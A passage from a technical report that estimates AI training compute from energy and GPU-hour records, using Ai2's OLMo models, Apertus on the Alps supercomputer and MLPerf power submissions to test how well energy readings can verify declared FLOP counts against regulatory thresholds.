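| OLMo 2 13B (2024) | H100 | 257 MWh | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.0–9.0 × 10^23 | 31% | 1.6–13 × 10^23 |
| Olmo 3 7B (2025) | H100 | 146 MWh | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.7–5.1 × 10^23 | 29% | 0.93–7.4 × 10^23 |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | H100 | 681 MWh | 1.06 × 10^24 | 0.80–2.4 × 10^24 | 26% | 0.43–3.5 × 10^24 |

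The ceiling for each run is five times the low end of the range estimated from its known power draw. OLMo 2 7B, for example, used 131 MWh. At 607 watts per GPU, that is about 216,000 GPU-hours, enough for 7.7 × 10^23 FLOPs at the H100's peak.

All eight runs fall inside the chip-known range, although OLMoE is barely inside. Six fall inside the power-known range, including the LUMI run, which would fall outside if its energy covered only 2 trillion tokens.

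The two that fail are small models, as is Llama 3.1 8B, which failed with Meta's figures. An even smaller experimental OLMo, with 20 million parameters, used 0.8 MWh, including cooling, to train on 1.7 trillion tokens, which implies a utilisation of only about 5%. The 20% minimum is clearly too high for small models. A regulator has little reason to check these models, which are all far below any legal threshold, but a mixture-of-experts model with few active parameters can behave like a small model.

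The highest utilisation among the eight runs is 31%, well below the top of the range. Assuming the middle of the range, 40%, would have overestimated utilisation for every run of Ai2's models.

The training energy of OLMo 2 13B is uncertain. Walsh and colleagues list 257 MWh before PUE, while Morrison's 2025 study lists 230 MWh. The ratio is almost exactly 1.12, the data center's PUE, so PUE was probably applied wrongly in one of the two tables. Using the lower figure raises utilisation to 34%, and the model still passes the test.

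### What Olmo 3's GPU-hours add

Ai2 also published GPU-hours for Olmo 3. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists 234,475 for pretraining the 7B model and 1,050,287 for the 32B. Average power per GPU was 621 watts for the 7B model and 649 for the 32B, slightly above the 607 watts from the earlier experiments. Estimating GPU-hours from energy with the 607-watt figure therefore gives results only 2% to 7% too high, which is encouraging for anyone who has to use a power reading from another project.

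*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports training speeds of 7,700 tokens per second per GPU for the 7B model and 1,960 for the 32B. At those speeds, processing the training tokens would have taken about 214,000 GPU-hours for the 7B and 779,000 for the 32B. The actual GPU-hours were higher, which means the 7B run lost about 9% of its GPU time, much like BLOOM, and the 32B run lost 26%.

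The team reports utilisation of 43% for the 7B model and 41% for the 32B, well above the averages of 30% and 28% calculated from the GPU-hours. Lost time explains most of the gap for the 32B. For the 7B, most of the gap seems to come from attention, since counting its FLOPs brings 7,700 tokens per second to about 43% of peak.

The 32B model's records have small inconsistencies that don't affect containment. Ettinger's team reports pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, over about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024. That comes to 977,000 GPU-hours, 7% fewer than the later study lists. The later study also rounds the token count up to 6 trillion, which would raise the FLOPs by 9%.

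The published energy totals are less reliable than the GPU readings behind them. To estimate facility energy, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* multiplies GPU energy by 1.74 to include the rest of the IT equipment, then by a PUE of 1.2. The 1.74 comes from Epoch AI's general estimates for data centers, not from readings on this cluster. The paper puts the 32B run at 1,423 MWh, which implies 1,129 watts of IT power per GPU. That is about 9 kW per eight-GPU server, more than the 8.4 kW that Newkirk and colleagues' H100 server reached in a stress test. Storage and networking could account for some of the excess, but the 1.74 factor is probably too high.

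An outsider has to know about the factor, whether or not it is right. Someone who removed the PUE from the 1,423 MWh and divided the rest by 649 watts, the power of a GPU alone, would get a power-known range starting at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. The model's 1.06 × 10^24 FLOPs would fail the test because it is below that range.

These energy and compute figures are a poor guide to a model's capability, as a newer model shows. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that a redesigned 7B model trained about as fast as Olmo 3 7B in early tests but matched its score on a general-knowledge benchmark with 49% fewer tokens. If that speed held, the redesigned model needed only about half the energy to reach the same score.

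### Power drops to a sixth while the model saves

Morrison and colleagues also plotted GPU power over the early part of OLMo 2 7B's training. Power stayed above 600 watts, more than 85% of the H100's 700-watt rating, while the model trained. It fell to just over 100 watts, about 15% of the rating, each time the software saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model from which training can resume).

These pauses distort an estimate from energy less than one from GPU-hours. If GPUs spent 5% of their time saving checkpoints, they would lose 5% of their possible FLOPs, but the pauses would account for less than 1% of the energy. Dividing the energy by 600 watts therefore gives a running time that excludes most of the pauses. The advantage shrinks when the meter covers whole servers, because fans, processors and networks keep drawing power during the pauses.

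It also disappears when GPUs are repeating work, as they were for part of OPT's lost time. Ai2 has since shortened the pauses. Walsh and colleagues describe software that copies the model to ordinary memory and saves it in the background while training continues.

### The error from scaling up one node

Power for the A100 run was read every 25 milliseconds, but on only one node out of 27. At 340 watts per GPU, the run would have lasted about 59 days, which gives some 200 million readings and an extremely precise average for that node. But if that node drew 5% more power than the average node, the total for the cluster is 5% too high, no matter how many readings there are. Averaging four randomly chosen nodes would roughly halve the typical error.

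One node is probably a reasonable sample for pretraining, because all the GPUs work through each training step together and so tend to speed up and pause at the same time. Nodes still differ in temperature and chip quality. For OLMo 2 7B, the sampled node's power reading would have had to be another 17% too high before the correct FLOP count fell below the range.

The node count is another source of error, because LUMI provided "up to" 256 nodes and the number in use may have varied. Ai2 trained both OLMo 2 models partly on a cluster in Texas and partly on another in Iowa, but used only the main cluster's PUE for each model. The energy figures also leave out downtime, according to Groeneveld and colleagues, whereas a utility meter would include it.

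Sampling one node would badly misestimate energy use in reinforcement learning, where different GPUs do different jobs. When the reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B was trained, some GPUs generated answers while others updated the model. The GPUs generating answers drew about 600 watts each. Those updating the model averaged 212 watts, because they spent around three quarters of their time waiting for answers. Scaling up the power of one answer-generating node would overestimate the GPU energy of this stage by 23%, and scaling up that of a model-updating node would underestimate it by 57%.

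Even these figures are only partly measured. In all four of Ai2's reinforcement learning runs, the energy for generating answers equals GPU-hours times exactly 600 watts, before overheads. Ai2 calls the 600 watts an estimate, so this part of the energy was calculated from an estimated power draw.

### Reinforcement learning breaks the 20% minimum

A bigger problem for the conversion is low utilisation in the same stage. The GPUs that updated the 32B reasoning model processed about 18.7 billion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^21 FLOPs. If the other GPUs generated each of those tokens once, at 2 FLOPs per parameter, they added about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs. The two groups used 95,900 GPU-hours, so utilisation was around 1.4%. Even if the GPUs had generated ten times as many tokens and discarded most of them, utilisation would be below 5%.

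Generating text one token at a time keeps a GPU's memory busy and its power high but uses little of its arithmetic capacity. Converting this stage's energy to FLOPs at 607 watts gives a power-known range that starts at 5.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, more than ten times the estimated total.

The effect on the whole Olmo 3 run is small because this stage used only 7% as much energy as pretraining. It would be serious for a developer that used as much energy on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Ai2 moved in that direction with Olmo 3.1, when it continued the 32B model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That added about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the original stage used.

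### Development used more energy than the final models

Ai2 also recorded the energy used by experiments, failed runs and tests of different settings. For the models up to OLMo 2 13B, Morrison and colleagues count 813 development runs, which used 459 MWh. The final runs used 913 MWh, so development added 50% to the energy used for training.

For Olmo 3, development took 82% of the GPU-hours, excluding the generation of synthetic data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* presents this as a rise from about 50%, but the older figure is a percentage of the final runs, while the 82% is a share of the total. Relative to the final runs, development rose from about half the energy to more than four times as much. The 2026 study attributes the growth to added training stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

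A site meter would be more misleading here than for BLOOM, whose final run accounted for 37% of BigScience's project total. Ai2's Texas cluster used roughly 10.3 GWh for Olmo 3, including estimated overheads. If a regulator removed the overheads correctly but attributed all the remaining energy to the final models, the power-known range would be 5.8 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOPs. Pretraining the two models took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, so the estimate would be several times too high, and the top of the range would exceed the European threshold.

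Ai2 generated the synthetic data on Frontier, where the same meter would not have recorded the energy use. That work used about 2 GWh by the study's estimate, slightly more than all the final training runs combined.

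## Apertus: a 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP run with an assumed power draw

Apertus 70B is an open language model that EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained in 2025. Its training run used 6.74 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is two-thirds of the European threshold and far more than any of Ai2's runs used. Its developers based their energy figure on an assumed power draw and an assumed run time, whereas Ai2 used power readings.

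*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that training took around 6 million GPU-hours and about 5 GWh. These figures imply different amounts of computing: utilisation is 32% if calculated from the GPU-hours and 21% if calculated from the energy.

### A FLOP count from the model's dimensions

The model has 80 layers and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096. The team wrote a short script that adds up the operations in one forward pass, instead of using 6 × parameters × tokens. It counts the large matrix multiplications in each layer, attention, the small normalisation steps, and the final step that scores all 131,072 vocabulary entries.

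With the published dimensions, a forward pass takes about 1.5 × 10^11 FLOPs per token. The backward pass takes twice as much, so the total is

3 × 1.498 × 10^11 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 6.74 × 10^24 FLOPs.

These are model FLOPs, since the factor of 3 does not include recomputing activations. Attention accounts for about 7% of them. The simple formula, with 70 billion parameters, gives 6.3 × 10^24.

Nothing in this count depends on GPU-hours, so it can serve as a test of them, though not of the imputed energy.

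### The 5 GWh describes a projected schedule

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the model "can be realistically trained in approximately 90 days on 4096 GPUs", including overheads, once a working production environment exists. That comes to 8.85 million GPU-hours. They assume 560 watts for each GH200, an NVIDIA module that combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, and

4,096 × 90 × 24 hours × 560 W ≈ 4.95 GWh.

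The 5 GWh figure is the energy that a future team might need to repeat the run. At the same assumed power draw, the 6 million GPU-hours that the Apertus team says it used would come to 3.36 GWh.

The lower figure, 6 million GPU-hours, is also incomplete because, according to the team, it excludes loading the model, early performance problems, failures and downtime. At 4,096 GPUs, each GPU processed 723 tokens per second, so 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million GPU-hours at that speed. The 6 million figure therefore includes almost no lost time, while the 90-day schedule allows for losing about 35% of the time, similar to what PaLM lost.

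The GH200's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, the same as the H100's. Both energy figures cover only computing equipment, so there is no PUE to remove:

| Energy figure | GPU-hours behind it | Implied utilisation | Power-known range at 560 W | Chip-known range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.36 GWh | 6 million, reported as used | 32% | 4.3–13 × 10^24 | 1.5–12 × 10^24 |
| 5 GWh | 8.9 million, projected | 21% | 6.4–19 × 10^24 | 2.2–18 × 10^24 |

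The disclosed 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP falls inside all four ranges, but with the 5 GWh figure it is only 6% above the bottom of the power-known range. If the developers had used the simple formula, they would have declared 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just below that range, so whether Apertus passes depends on how they counted attention.

None of these ranges could settle whether the model exceeded the European threshold, because 10^25 lies inside every one of them.

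### What a GH200 draws on Alps

The chip-known range depends on the chip's rated power, which isn't obvious for this module. *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips* (2026) gives a design power of roughly 900 to 1,000 watts for the GPU, the processor and their memory combined. The table uses 1,000 watts, so it assumes a system power of 600 to 1,600 watts.

That range is too high for Apertus. Its developers assumed a power draw of 560 watts and report a limit of 660 watts per module. JUPITER, a German supercomputer with the same modules, limits them to about 680 watts to save energy. An outsider could not infer either limit from the chip alone.

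Power per chip also depends on how the site fills its cabinets. In Alps, the supercomputer it used for Apertus, CSCS puts seven blades in each chassis, which has room for eight. This lets it give each GPU more power without exceeding the cabinet's power limit.

The 660 watts doesn't cover the whole server. A presentation by HPE (2024), which built Alps, lists a default limit of 2,852 watts for a node with four of these modules, which corresponds to 660 watts per module. The four modules account for 2,640 watts, so the remaining 212 watts are presumably for other parts of the node. That would add 53 watts per module, before counting the network switches.

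The actual power draw during training may well have been above 560 watts. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the modules as typically limited by power rather than heat when training language models, which suggests that they ran close to the power cap. The paper reports no power readings, so the average draw is unknown.

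If the modules had drawn 660 watts throughout and the rest of each node another 53 watts per module, the 6 million GPU-hours would have used 4.3 GWh. An outsider who converted that energy to GPU-hours at 560 watts would get an implied utilisation of 25% and a range of 5.4 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOPs. Apertus would still pass, and the error in power matters less than the uncertainty about GPU-hours.

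A GH200 capped at 660 watts can't reach its nominal peak, so utilisation calculated against that peak understates how well the developers used the hardware. A 20% minimum utilisation is therefore stricter for a power-capped chip than for an uncapped one.

### Electricity that added nothing to the model

Apertus was the first complete training campaign of its size on Alps, a shared scientific machine. Coles and colleagues describe large swings in speed and frequent restarts during the early production runs. The main causes were slow file storage, which other users' jobs disrupted, and a fault in NVIDIA's driver that interrupted the processors. Moving the training data to solid-state drives and disabling the faulty driver feature made the speed much steadier. Before these fixes, the GPUs used some electricity while waiting for data.

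Crashes also wasted electricity on repeated work. A CSCS presentation describes a language-model job that failed about every two hours on 512 nodes, the same number used in the first stage of the Apertus 70B run. The engineers traced many of the crashes to a Linux kernel bug that other developers had fixed in 2022, but the version on Alps lacked the fix.

The software saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. At the final speed of about 5.7 seconds per step, checkpoints were about 24 minutes apart, so a crash at a random moment would lose 12 minutes of training on average. With one crash every two hours, the GPUs would spend about 10% of their time redoing lost work, plus the time needed to restart.

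Other losses were smaller or harder to price:

- A faulty NVIDIA library made large jobs almost certain to crash on startup until the engineers replaced it.
- CSCS kept spare nodes ready so that a job could restart quickly after a hardware failure. They would have drawn idle power.
- The 70B model once produced an invalid error value, probably because of a hardware fault, and the team went back to a checkpoint.
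- The team trained the smaller Apertus 8B on 300 billion tokens in an 8-bit format, then discarded the work when the model's errors rose sharply. At the reported speed this took about 9,500 GPU-hours, or 5 MWh.

A storm interrupted the lake-water cooling system, and other projects sometimes had priority on the machine. These delays could lengthen the run without raising its electricity use much, provided the GPUs were off or running other projects. A regulator who multiplied the number of GPUs by the calendar time would still count those hours.

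One change had the opposite effect. The engineers turned on an NVIDIA setting that shifts power from a module's memory to its processing cores, which raised training speed within the same power limit and so produced more FLOPs from the same electricity.

The run's length gives a rough idea of the total loss. The team trained on 2,048 GPUs for the first 4.4 trillion tokens and on 4,096 after that. At 723 tokens per second per GPU, the two stages would have taken 76 days, but Coles and colleagues put the run at roughly three months. If the GPUs stayed reserved for the extra two weeks, the run took about 7 million GPU-hours, and utilisation averaged 27%. This estimate is imprecise because the run length is approximate, but it falls between the two published figures, where the true number probably lies.

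### Apertus 1.5 and its 2 million logged GPU-hours

EPFL's technical report *Apertus 1.5*, published in October 2026, has better records. It describes the release as an extension of the first version. The team continued training the existing 8B and 70B models on text, images and audio, and increased the length of text they can handle.

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of nodes, tokens, speed and elapsed hours for each phase. The logged phases add up to 2.05 million GPU-hours. At the same 560 watts per GPU, this comes to 1.15 GWh, which the paper gives as 1.1 GWh.

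They compare this 1.1 GWh with the 5 GWh for Apertus 1.0 and describe the method as the same. The methods differ slightly, because the new figure uses logged hours and the old one uses a projected schedule. Using reported hours for both would make the comparison 1.1 GWh against 3.4 GWh.

The Apertus 1.5 report doesn't state total FLOPs, but dividing each phase's FLOP/s by its tokens per second gives the FLOPs per token. The 70B model used about 4.6 × 10^11 FLOPs per token in the main phases and 1.4 × 10^12 in the last one, where attention over sequences of 262,144 tokens accounts for most of the computation. Multiplying by the tokens in each phase and adding the results gives 1.11 × 10^24 FLOPs for the 70B model and 0.25 × 10^24 for the 8B, a total of 1.36 × 10^24.

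The average utilisation is therefore 19%, and the range estimated with power known, 1.5 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOPs, just misses the calculated total. The 70B model reached 20% to 33% utilisation while training, but Xu and colleagues report that startups, checkpoints and stalls made its effective speed roughly 30% lower. For about two weeks, training ran only on nights and weekends because another project needed the whole machine. These losses make the 35% utilisation implied by the earlier 90-day schedule look realistic for Alps.

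### If the meter covers the whole project

The Apertus 1.5 team received 9 million GPU-hours for the whole project, which Xu and colleagues convert to about 5 GWh. The figure for Apertus 1.0 is the same, but it covers only a single training run. The logged phases of Apertus 1.5 account for 23% of the allocation, whereas BLOOM's final run accounted for a larger share of its project. The rest of the allocation includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, evaluations, experiments and some training phases missing from the logs.

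Now suppose that a regulator has a meter reading for the whole allocation, while the declaration covers only the logged phases:

| Energy converted | Power-known range | Utilisation implied by 1.36 × 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Logged phases, 1.15 GWh | 1.5–4.4 × 10^24 | 19% |
| Whole project, 5 GWh | 6.4–19 × 10^24 | 4% |

Even with the correct power and utilisation, the regulator would estimate 6.0 × 10^24 FLOPs, 4.4 times the declared figure. Assuming 40% utilisation, the middle of the usual range, would give 1.3 × 10^25, which is more than nine times the declared figure and above the European threshold. The declared figure would fall below both the power-known range, which starts at 4.7 times that figure, and the chip-known range, which starts at 2.2 × 10^24.

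Metered energy could increase the mismatch, because it would include idle time, which the 5 GWh figure excludes. A declaration that followed California's definition would reduce the mismatch, because it would include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the logged phases exclude.

The developer of a continued model also has to count the earlier training. Apertus 1.5 70B inherits the 6.74 × 10^24 FLOPs of its predecessor, so its total is at least 7.8 × 10^24. An energy meter that ran only during the 1.5 project would have missed the training that accounts for 86% of that total. A declaration of 7.8 × 10^24 FLOPs would still pass, because it falls inside the range calculated from the project's 5 GWh. It falls there only because the energy used for experiments and other work on 1.5 happens to make up for the missing energy from 2025.

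## MLPerf Power: standardised energy readings for known training tasks

MLPerf Training is a benchmark, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, in which hardware and cloud companies compete to train the same models as fast as possible. Since 2024, companies have been able to submit power readings along with their times. The energy figures are based on these readings, which are taken under common rules, whereas the Apertus figure is based on assumed power. MLPerf doesn't publish FLOP counts, but outsiders can estimate them because it specifies the model and the data.

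### From server readings to a published total

According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, the benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality target. Training times vary by chance, so companies run each task several times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. Even so, most results are accurate only to within roughly 5%.

Under the power option described in *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues, 2024), each company uses the monitoring equipment already in its servers, because attaching external meters to a cluster with thousands of GPUs is impractical. A company that can't read servers individually may take readings from a power distribution unit that feeds several of them, as long as all of them are working on the task. For network switches, companies may submit an estimate with an explanation of the method.

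The company converts its power logs to a standard format. MLCommons' software then finds the run's start and stop times, integrates each server's power between them, and adds up the energy used by the servers and switches. Reviewers check the result against the system's specifications and the company's account of how accurate its monitoring is. MLCommons publishes the accepted results with their logs.

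The total leaves out separate storage servers and everything that happens before the training steps begin, including data preparation. It also leaves out cooling, except for fans inside the servers, so liquid-cooled systems look slightly more energy-efficient than air-cooled ones.

Tschand and colleagues reject TDP as a substitute for measurement because it is a design limit for cooling, and they say such ratings often grossly overestimate real consumption. They also reject readings from the GPUs alone, because other processors and networks do much of their work at different times from the GPUs. They object to PUE because it describes the building rather than the computers, and because MLCommons can't realistically verify each company's claims. MLPerf energy is therefore close to IT energy. It can test most of the conversion from energy to compute, but not the first step, in which a regulator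 converts a facility's electricity use into IT energy.

### Sixty-four times the GPUs, four times the energy

MLCommons published the first power results for training in June 2024, in round v4.0. They came from Sustainable Metal Cloud (SMC), a cloud service of the Singapore company Firmus. One of its tasks was to fine-tune Meta's Llama 2 70B to summarise government reports. SMC ran it on one, eight and 64 servers, each with eight H100s. Firmus' *MLPerf® Training V4.0* gives the energy and times, from which the GPU-hours and the power per GPU follow:

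| | 8 GPUs | 64 GPUs | 512 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 29.1 min | 5.4 min | 2.1 min |
| GPU-hours | 3.9 | 5.8 | 17.9 |
| Energy (million joules) | 11.8 | 20.4 | 45.8 |
| Network's part of the energy | none | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Power per GPU, servers only | 843 W | 731 W | 593 W |
| Power per GPU, with network | 843 W | 982 W | 710 W |

These are direct-current figures. Firmus also lists alternating-current totals, which are 1% to 3% higher.

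The energy used for the task rose by a factor of 3.9 between the smallest and the largest system, while the time fell by 93%. With perfect scaling, the energy would have stayed the same however many GPUs shared the work. Tschand and colleagues attribute the increase to the network switches and to GPUs spending more time on communication, which lowers their utilisation. The switches account for only 7.5 million of the extra 34 million joules. The rest comes from the servers, which ran for 4.6 times as many GPU-hours to finish the same task.

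A GPU waiting for data from other GPUs still uses a lot of power. The servers' power per GPU fell by only 30% between the smallest and largest systems, far less than the rise in GPU-hours. An energy check can't distinguish hours spent waiting from productive ones.

The network figures are much less certain than the server readings. SMC estimated 16.1 kW for the eight-server network and 59.6 kW for the 64-server one, based on 1,610 watts per switch and the share of ports in use. Multiplying those two inputs gives about 4.8 and 30.6 kW, so SMC's accepted figures must attribute more of each switch's power to the task than its share of the ports. Using the lower figures would cut the energy by 18% for 64 GPUs and 8% for 512.

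Multiplying the GPU-hours by the TDP of 700 watts gives an energy figure that is 17% too low for 8 GPUs, 29% too low for 64 and almost exactly right for 512. The two underestimates are for whole systems, so TDP may still overestimate what a chip alone draws, as Tschand and colleagues warn. The close match for 512 GPUs is a coincidence, because the lower power of waiting GPUs offset the energy that TDP leaves out.

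All three systems drew between 1.0 and 1.4 times TDP per GPU, well inside the assumed span of 0.6 to 1.6. But this is probably not new support for the span, because Newkirk and colleagues used benchmark readings from a cloud company that was very likely SMC.

### Counting FLOPs when the original weights are frozen

The task uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. NVIDIA's *Llama 2 70B LoRA* reports about 55 million added parameters, or 0.08% of the model.

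The formula should use all 70 billion parameters rather than 55 million, because every token still passes through all of them. The usual 6 FLOPs per parameter per token fall to 4, because frozen weights don't need the 2 that calculate weight changes. The backward pass still has to carry the error through every layer, since there are trainable parameters throughout the network. NVIDIA makes the same adjustment when it calculates utilisation, by multiplying the figure for full fine-tuning by two thirds.

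Attention matters more here than in most pretraining runs because the texts are long. MLCommons' *Introduction to MLPerf Training* gives a length of 8,192 tokens, the longest that fitted on a single eight-GPU system. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers with a width of 8,192, so with the attention formula from Google's PaLM paper, one sequence takes

(4 × 70 × 10^9 + 12 × 80 × 8,192 × 8,192) × 8,192 ≈ 2.8 × 10^15 FLOPs.

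Attention makes up nearly a fifth of this.

The total also depends on how many sequences the model needed to reach the quality target, which Firmus doesn't list with its energy results. The figures below assume an illustrative 3,000 sequences, or about 25 million tokens, for a total of 8.5 × 10^18 FLOPs. The FLOPs and utilisation scale in proportion to the number of sequences. The single-server run could have processed at most about 4,900 sequences at the H100's 16-bit peak, or 9,800 at its 8-bit peak.

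The number format is uncertain too. Firmus names NVIDIA's NeMo software but not the format. NVIDIA reported 904 trillion FLOP/s per H100 on the GPT-3 pretraining task in the same round, using 8-bit calculations. That is 46% of the 8-bit peak but 91% of the 16-bit peak, so an outsider who assumed a 16-bit format would have thought the speed implausible. SMC may well have used 8-bit calculations for fine-tuning, so the table shows both possibilities, with ranges in units of 10^18 FLOPs:

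| GPUs | Format | Ceiling | Power-known range | Implied utilisation | Chip-known range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16-bit | 14 | 2.8–8.3 | 61% | 2.1–17 |
| 64 | 16-bit | 21 | 4.1–12 | 41% | 3.6–29 |
| 512 | 16-bit | 64 | 13–38 | 13% | 8.1–65 |
| 8 | 8-bit | 28 | 5.5–17 | 31% | 4.2–33 |
| 64 | 8-bit | 41 | 8.2–25 | 21% | 7.2–58 |
| 512 | 8-bit | 128 | 26–77 | 7% | 16–130 |

With the 8-bit peak, the assumed 8.5 × 10^18 FLOPs fall inside both the power-known and chip-known ranges for 8 and 64 GPUs, and below both for 512. With the 16-bit peak, the assumed figure is 2% above the power-known range for 8 GPUs. For 512 GPUs, it is below the power-known range but just inside the chip-known one.

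The assumed number of sequences can't explain all of this. If the three runs did the same amount of computing, their utilisation differs by a factor of 4.6. The power-known range spans only a factor of 3, so no single FLOP total could put both the smallest and the largest run inside it. Both could fall inside the range only if the 512-GPU run processed at least 54% more sequences. It may have, because large clusters usually process more text in each training step, which can increase the total amount of text a model needs.

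Efficiency falls just as sharply, from about 720 billion FLOPs per joule on one server to 415 billion on eight and 185 billion on 64. Ai2's training run for OLMo 2 13B, which was much longer and used the same type of GPU, achieved about 500 billion, counting only the GPUs' energy.

The power-known ranges in the table use each system's own power, so the energy cancels out and only the GPU-hours matter. The energy reading would affect the estimate if an outsider instead applied the single server's 843 watts per GPU to the larger systems. This overestimates the GPU-hours by 17% for the 64-GPU system and underestimates them by 16% for the 512-GPU system. The only outcome that changes is for the 64-GPU run, which falls just below the range when the 8-bit peak is used.

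### A known task is not a fixed number of FLOPs

Companies can also reach the same quality target with very different amounts of computing. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), HPE describes three runs of the Llama 3.1 405B task on the same rack of GPUs. The first took 475 minutes. The second took 158 minutes because HPE shortened the warm-up phase, in which the model learns in smaller steps. The third also processed less text per step and took 50 minutes. HPE calls this a tenfold energy saving.

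HPE made these changes in the benchmark's "open" division, which gives companies more freedom than the "closed" one. If most of the saving came from doing less computing, that is reassuring for an energy check, because the FLOPs and the energy would have fallen together. But the saving also means that a task's name and quality target aren't enough to work out its FLOPs, so an outsider needs the number of tokens from the run's log.

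Another submission in the same round shows an advantage of estimating compute from energy rather than accelerator-hours. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, ran the Llama 2 task on NVIDIA H200s, which drew about 700 watts each, and on NVIDIA GH200s in the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which drew about 510. With equal numbers of GPUs, the GH200s took 30% to 35% longer but used 2% to 5% less energy, calculated as power multiplied by time.

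The two chips have the same 16-bit peak, so an outsider who assumed the same utilisation for both would estimate about a third more FLOPs for the GH200 runs from accelerator-hours, although the task was the same. If the outsider started from energy instead and assumed the same power for both chips, the two estimates would nearly agree. These are KRAI's observations rather than reviewed power results, but they suggest that energy can be a better guide than accelerator-hours when a site limits its chips' power, as CSCS did for Apertus.

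### Few companies submit power readings

Tschand and colleagues analysed 1,841 energy measurements, of which only 12 are for training. The rest are for inference, the use of a model after training. Round v4.0 had more than 205 performance results from 17 organisations, according to AIwire (2024), but only SMC provided power data.

Later rounds had few power submissions. In v4.1, also in 2024, Dell made the only one. Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training* reports 155 results in that round. MLCommons (2025) counted 201 results in v5.0, where Lenovo, submitting power results for the first time, was the only company to do so. For v6.0, in June 2026, neither the MLCommons (2026) release nor the statements from the 24 submitters mention a power result.

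*Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports that Lenovo used 6.11 gigajoules to fine-tune a language model on two Blackwell GPUs, roughly the energy needed to heat a small home for a winter. This figure must be an error. Two GPUs would need 18 days to use that much energy even at 2,000 watts each, and Lenovo completed the Llama 2 task in 6.94 minutes on 32 H200s. The correct unit is probably megajoules, which would make the energy about half of what SMC's single server used. A thousandfold error is large enough to detect even with ranges as wide as these.

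All of these energy figures are for fine-tuning, but most of a large model's training compute usually goes into pretraining. Tschand and colleagues mention training submissions that drew up to 500 kW, more than the 363 kW that SMC's 512 GPUs averaged on the Llama 2 task, so MLCommons' database may include a heavier task. However, their analysis of training energy covers only Llama 2. For the large pretraining tasks in v5.0 and v6.0, companies have publicised times and speeds rather than energy.

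### Minutes of training as a guide to months

Even the pretraining tasks reproduce only a tiny part of a real run. In v6.0, Microsoft Azure completed the Llama 3.1 405B task on 8,192 GPUs in 7.07 minutes, according to NVIDIA, or 965 GPU-hours. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train the actual model, although on older chips. For the GPT-3 task in v4.0, NVIDIA used 11,616 H100s for 3.4 minutes. At 904 trillion FLOP/s each, they would have performed about 2.1 × 10^21 FLOPs, less than 1% of GPT-3's total.

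Hardware rarely fails during runs this short, and these runs avoid much of the lost time that lowered average utilisation for BLOOM, PaLM and Olmo 3 32B. Companies also tune their software for the benchmark and can repeat a run that goes badly.

But utilisation can also be lower in benchmarks than in practice. SMC used 512 GPUs for a job that a single server could finish in half an hour, because the benchmark rewards speed. A developer paying for months of GPU time has good reason to avoid wasting that much of it. A regulator who takes a typical utilisation from MLPerf results could therefore get a figure that is too high or too low.

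The power readings are more useful because a regulator could take system power per accelerator from a benchmark on the same kind of server with the same kind of cooling. SMC immerses its servers in fluid and has removed their fans, and Firmus' *Global leadership* advertises about 30% better performance than air-cooled H100 systems. If an air-cooled server draws more power than SMC's, using SMC's figure for it would make the estimated FLOPs too high.

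MLPerf's measuring method could also work for full training runs, because it relies on equipment that large clusters already have. Tschand and colleagues suggest that it could help developers meet the AI Act's requirement to document energy use. MLPerf's rules would first need to change, because the benchmark integrates power between one start and one stop, while OPT's training restarted more than a hundred times. A regulator would have to decide whether the energy used between a crash and the next restart counts as part of the run.

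## Experiments on instrumented GPUs: how narrow the range gets after calibration

MLPerf provides measured energy, but outsiders have to estimate the FLOPs. In small experiments, researchers can record both, so they need fewer assumptions to convert energy into FLOPs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests estimating a whole data center's compute by multiplying the chips' measured energy use by the number of operations they perform per joule. It says the relationship between power and efficiency is complex, but may be possible to model with small error bars for any given workload.

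Estimates calibrated this way were typically within 10% to 15% of the true count on a pair of V100 GPUs, where conditions were much easier than in a data center.

### Two V100s and 88 artificial workloads

In 2026 a researcher tested the idea on a workstation with two V100s, the type of GPU OpenAI used for GPT-3. A program created language models of various shapes and trained them on random tokens, always in a 16-bit format. The researcher tried 91 configurations, dropped three that kept the GPUs active less than 80% of the time, and ran each of the other 88 ten times.

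PyTorch, a machine-learning library, counted the FLOPs from the sizes of the matrices as the program ran. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix, for example, takes about 2 × *m* × *k* × *n* FLOPs. The GPUs' built-in sensors measured power twice a second, and NVIDIA's monitoring software recorded memory activity and the data sent between the GPUs.

The estimator starts with the energy used above idle, subtracts the energy spent on moving data and on fixed overheads, and divides the rest by the energy per operation:

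**trillions of FLOPs = (*E* − *a* × *D* − *b* × *N* − *P* × *t*) ÷ *c***

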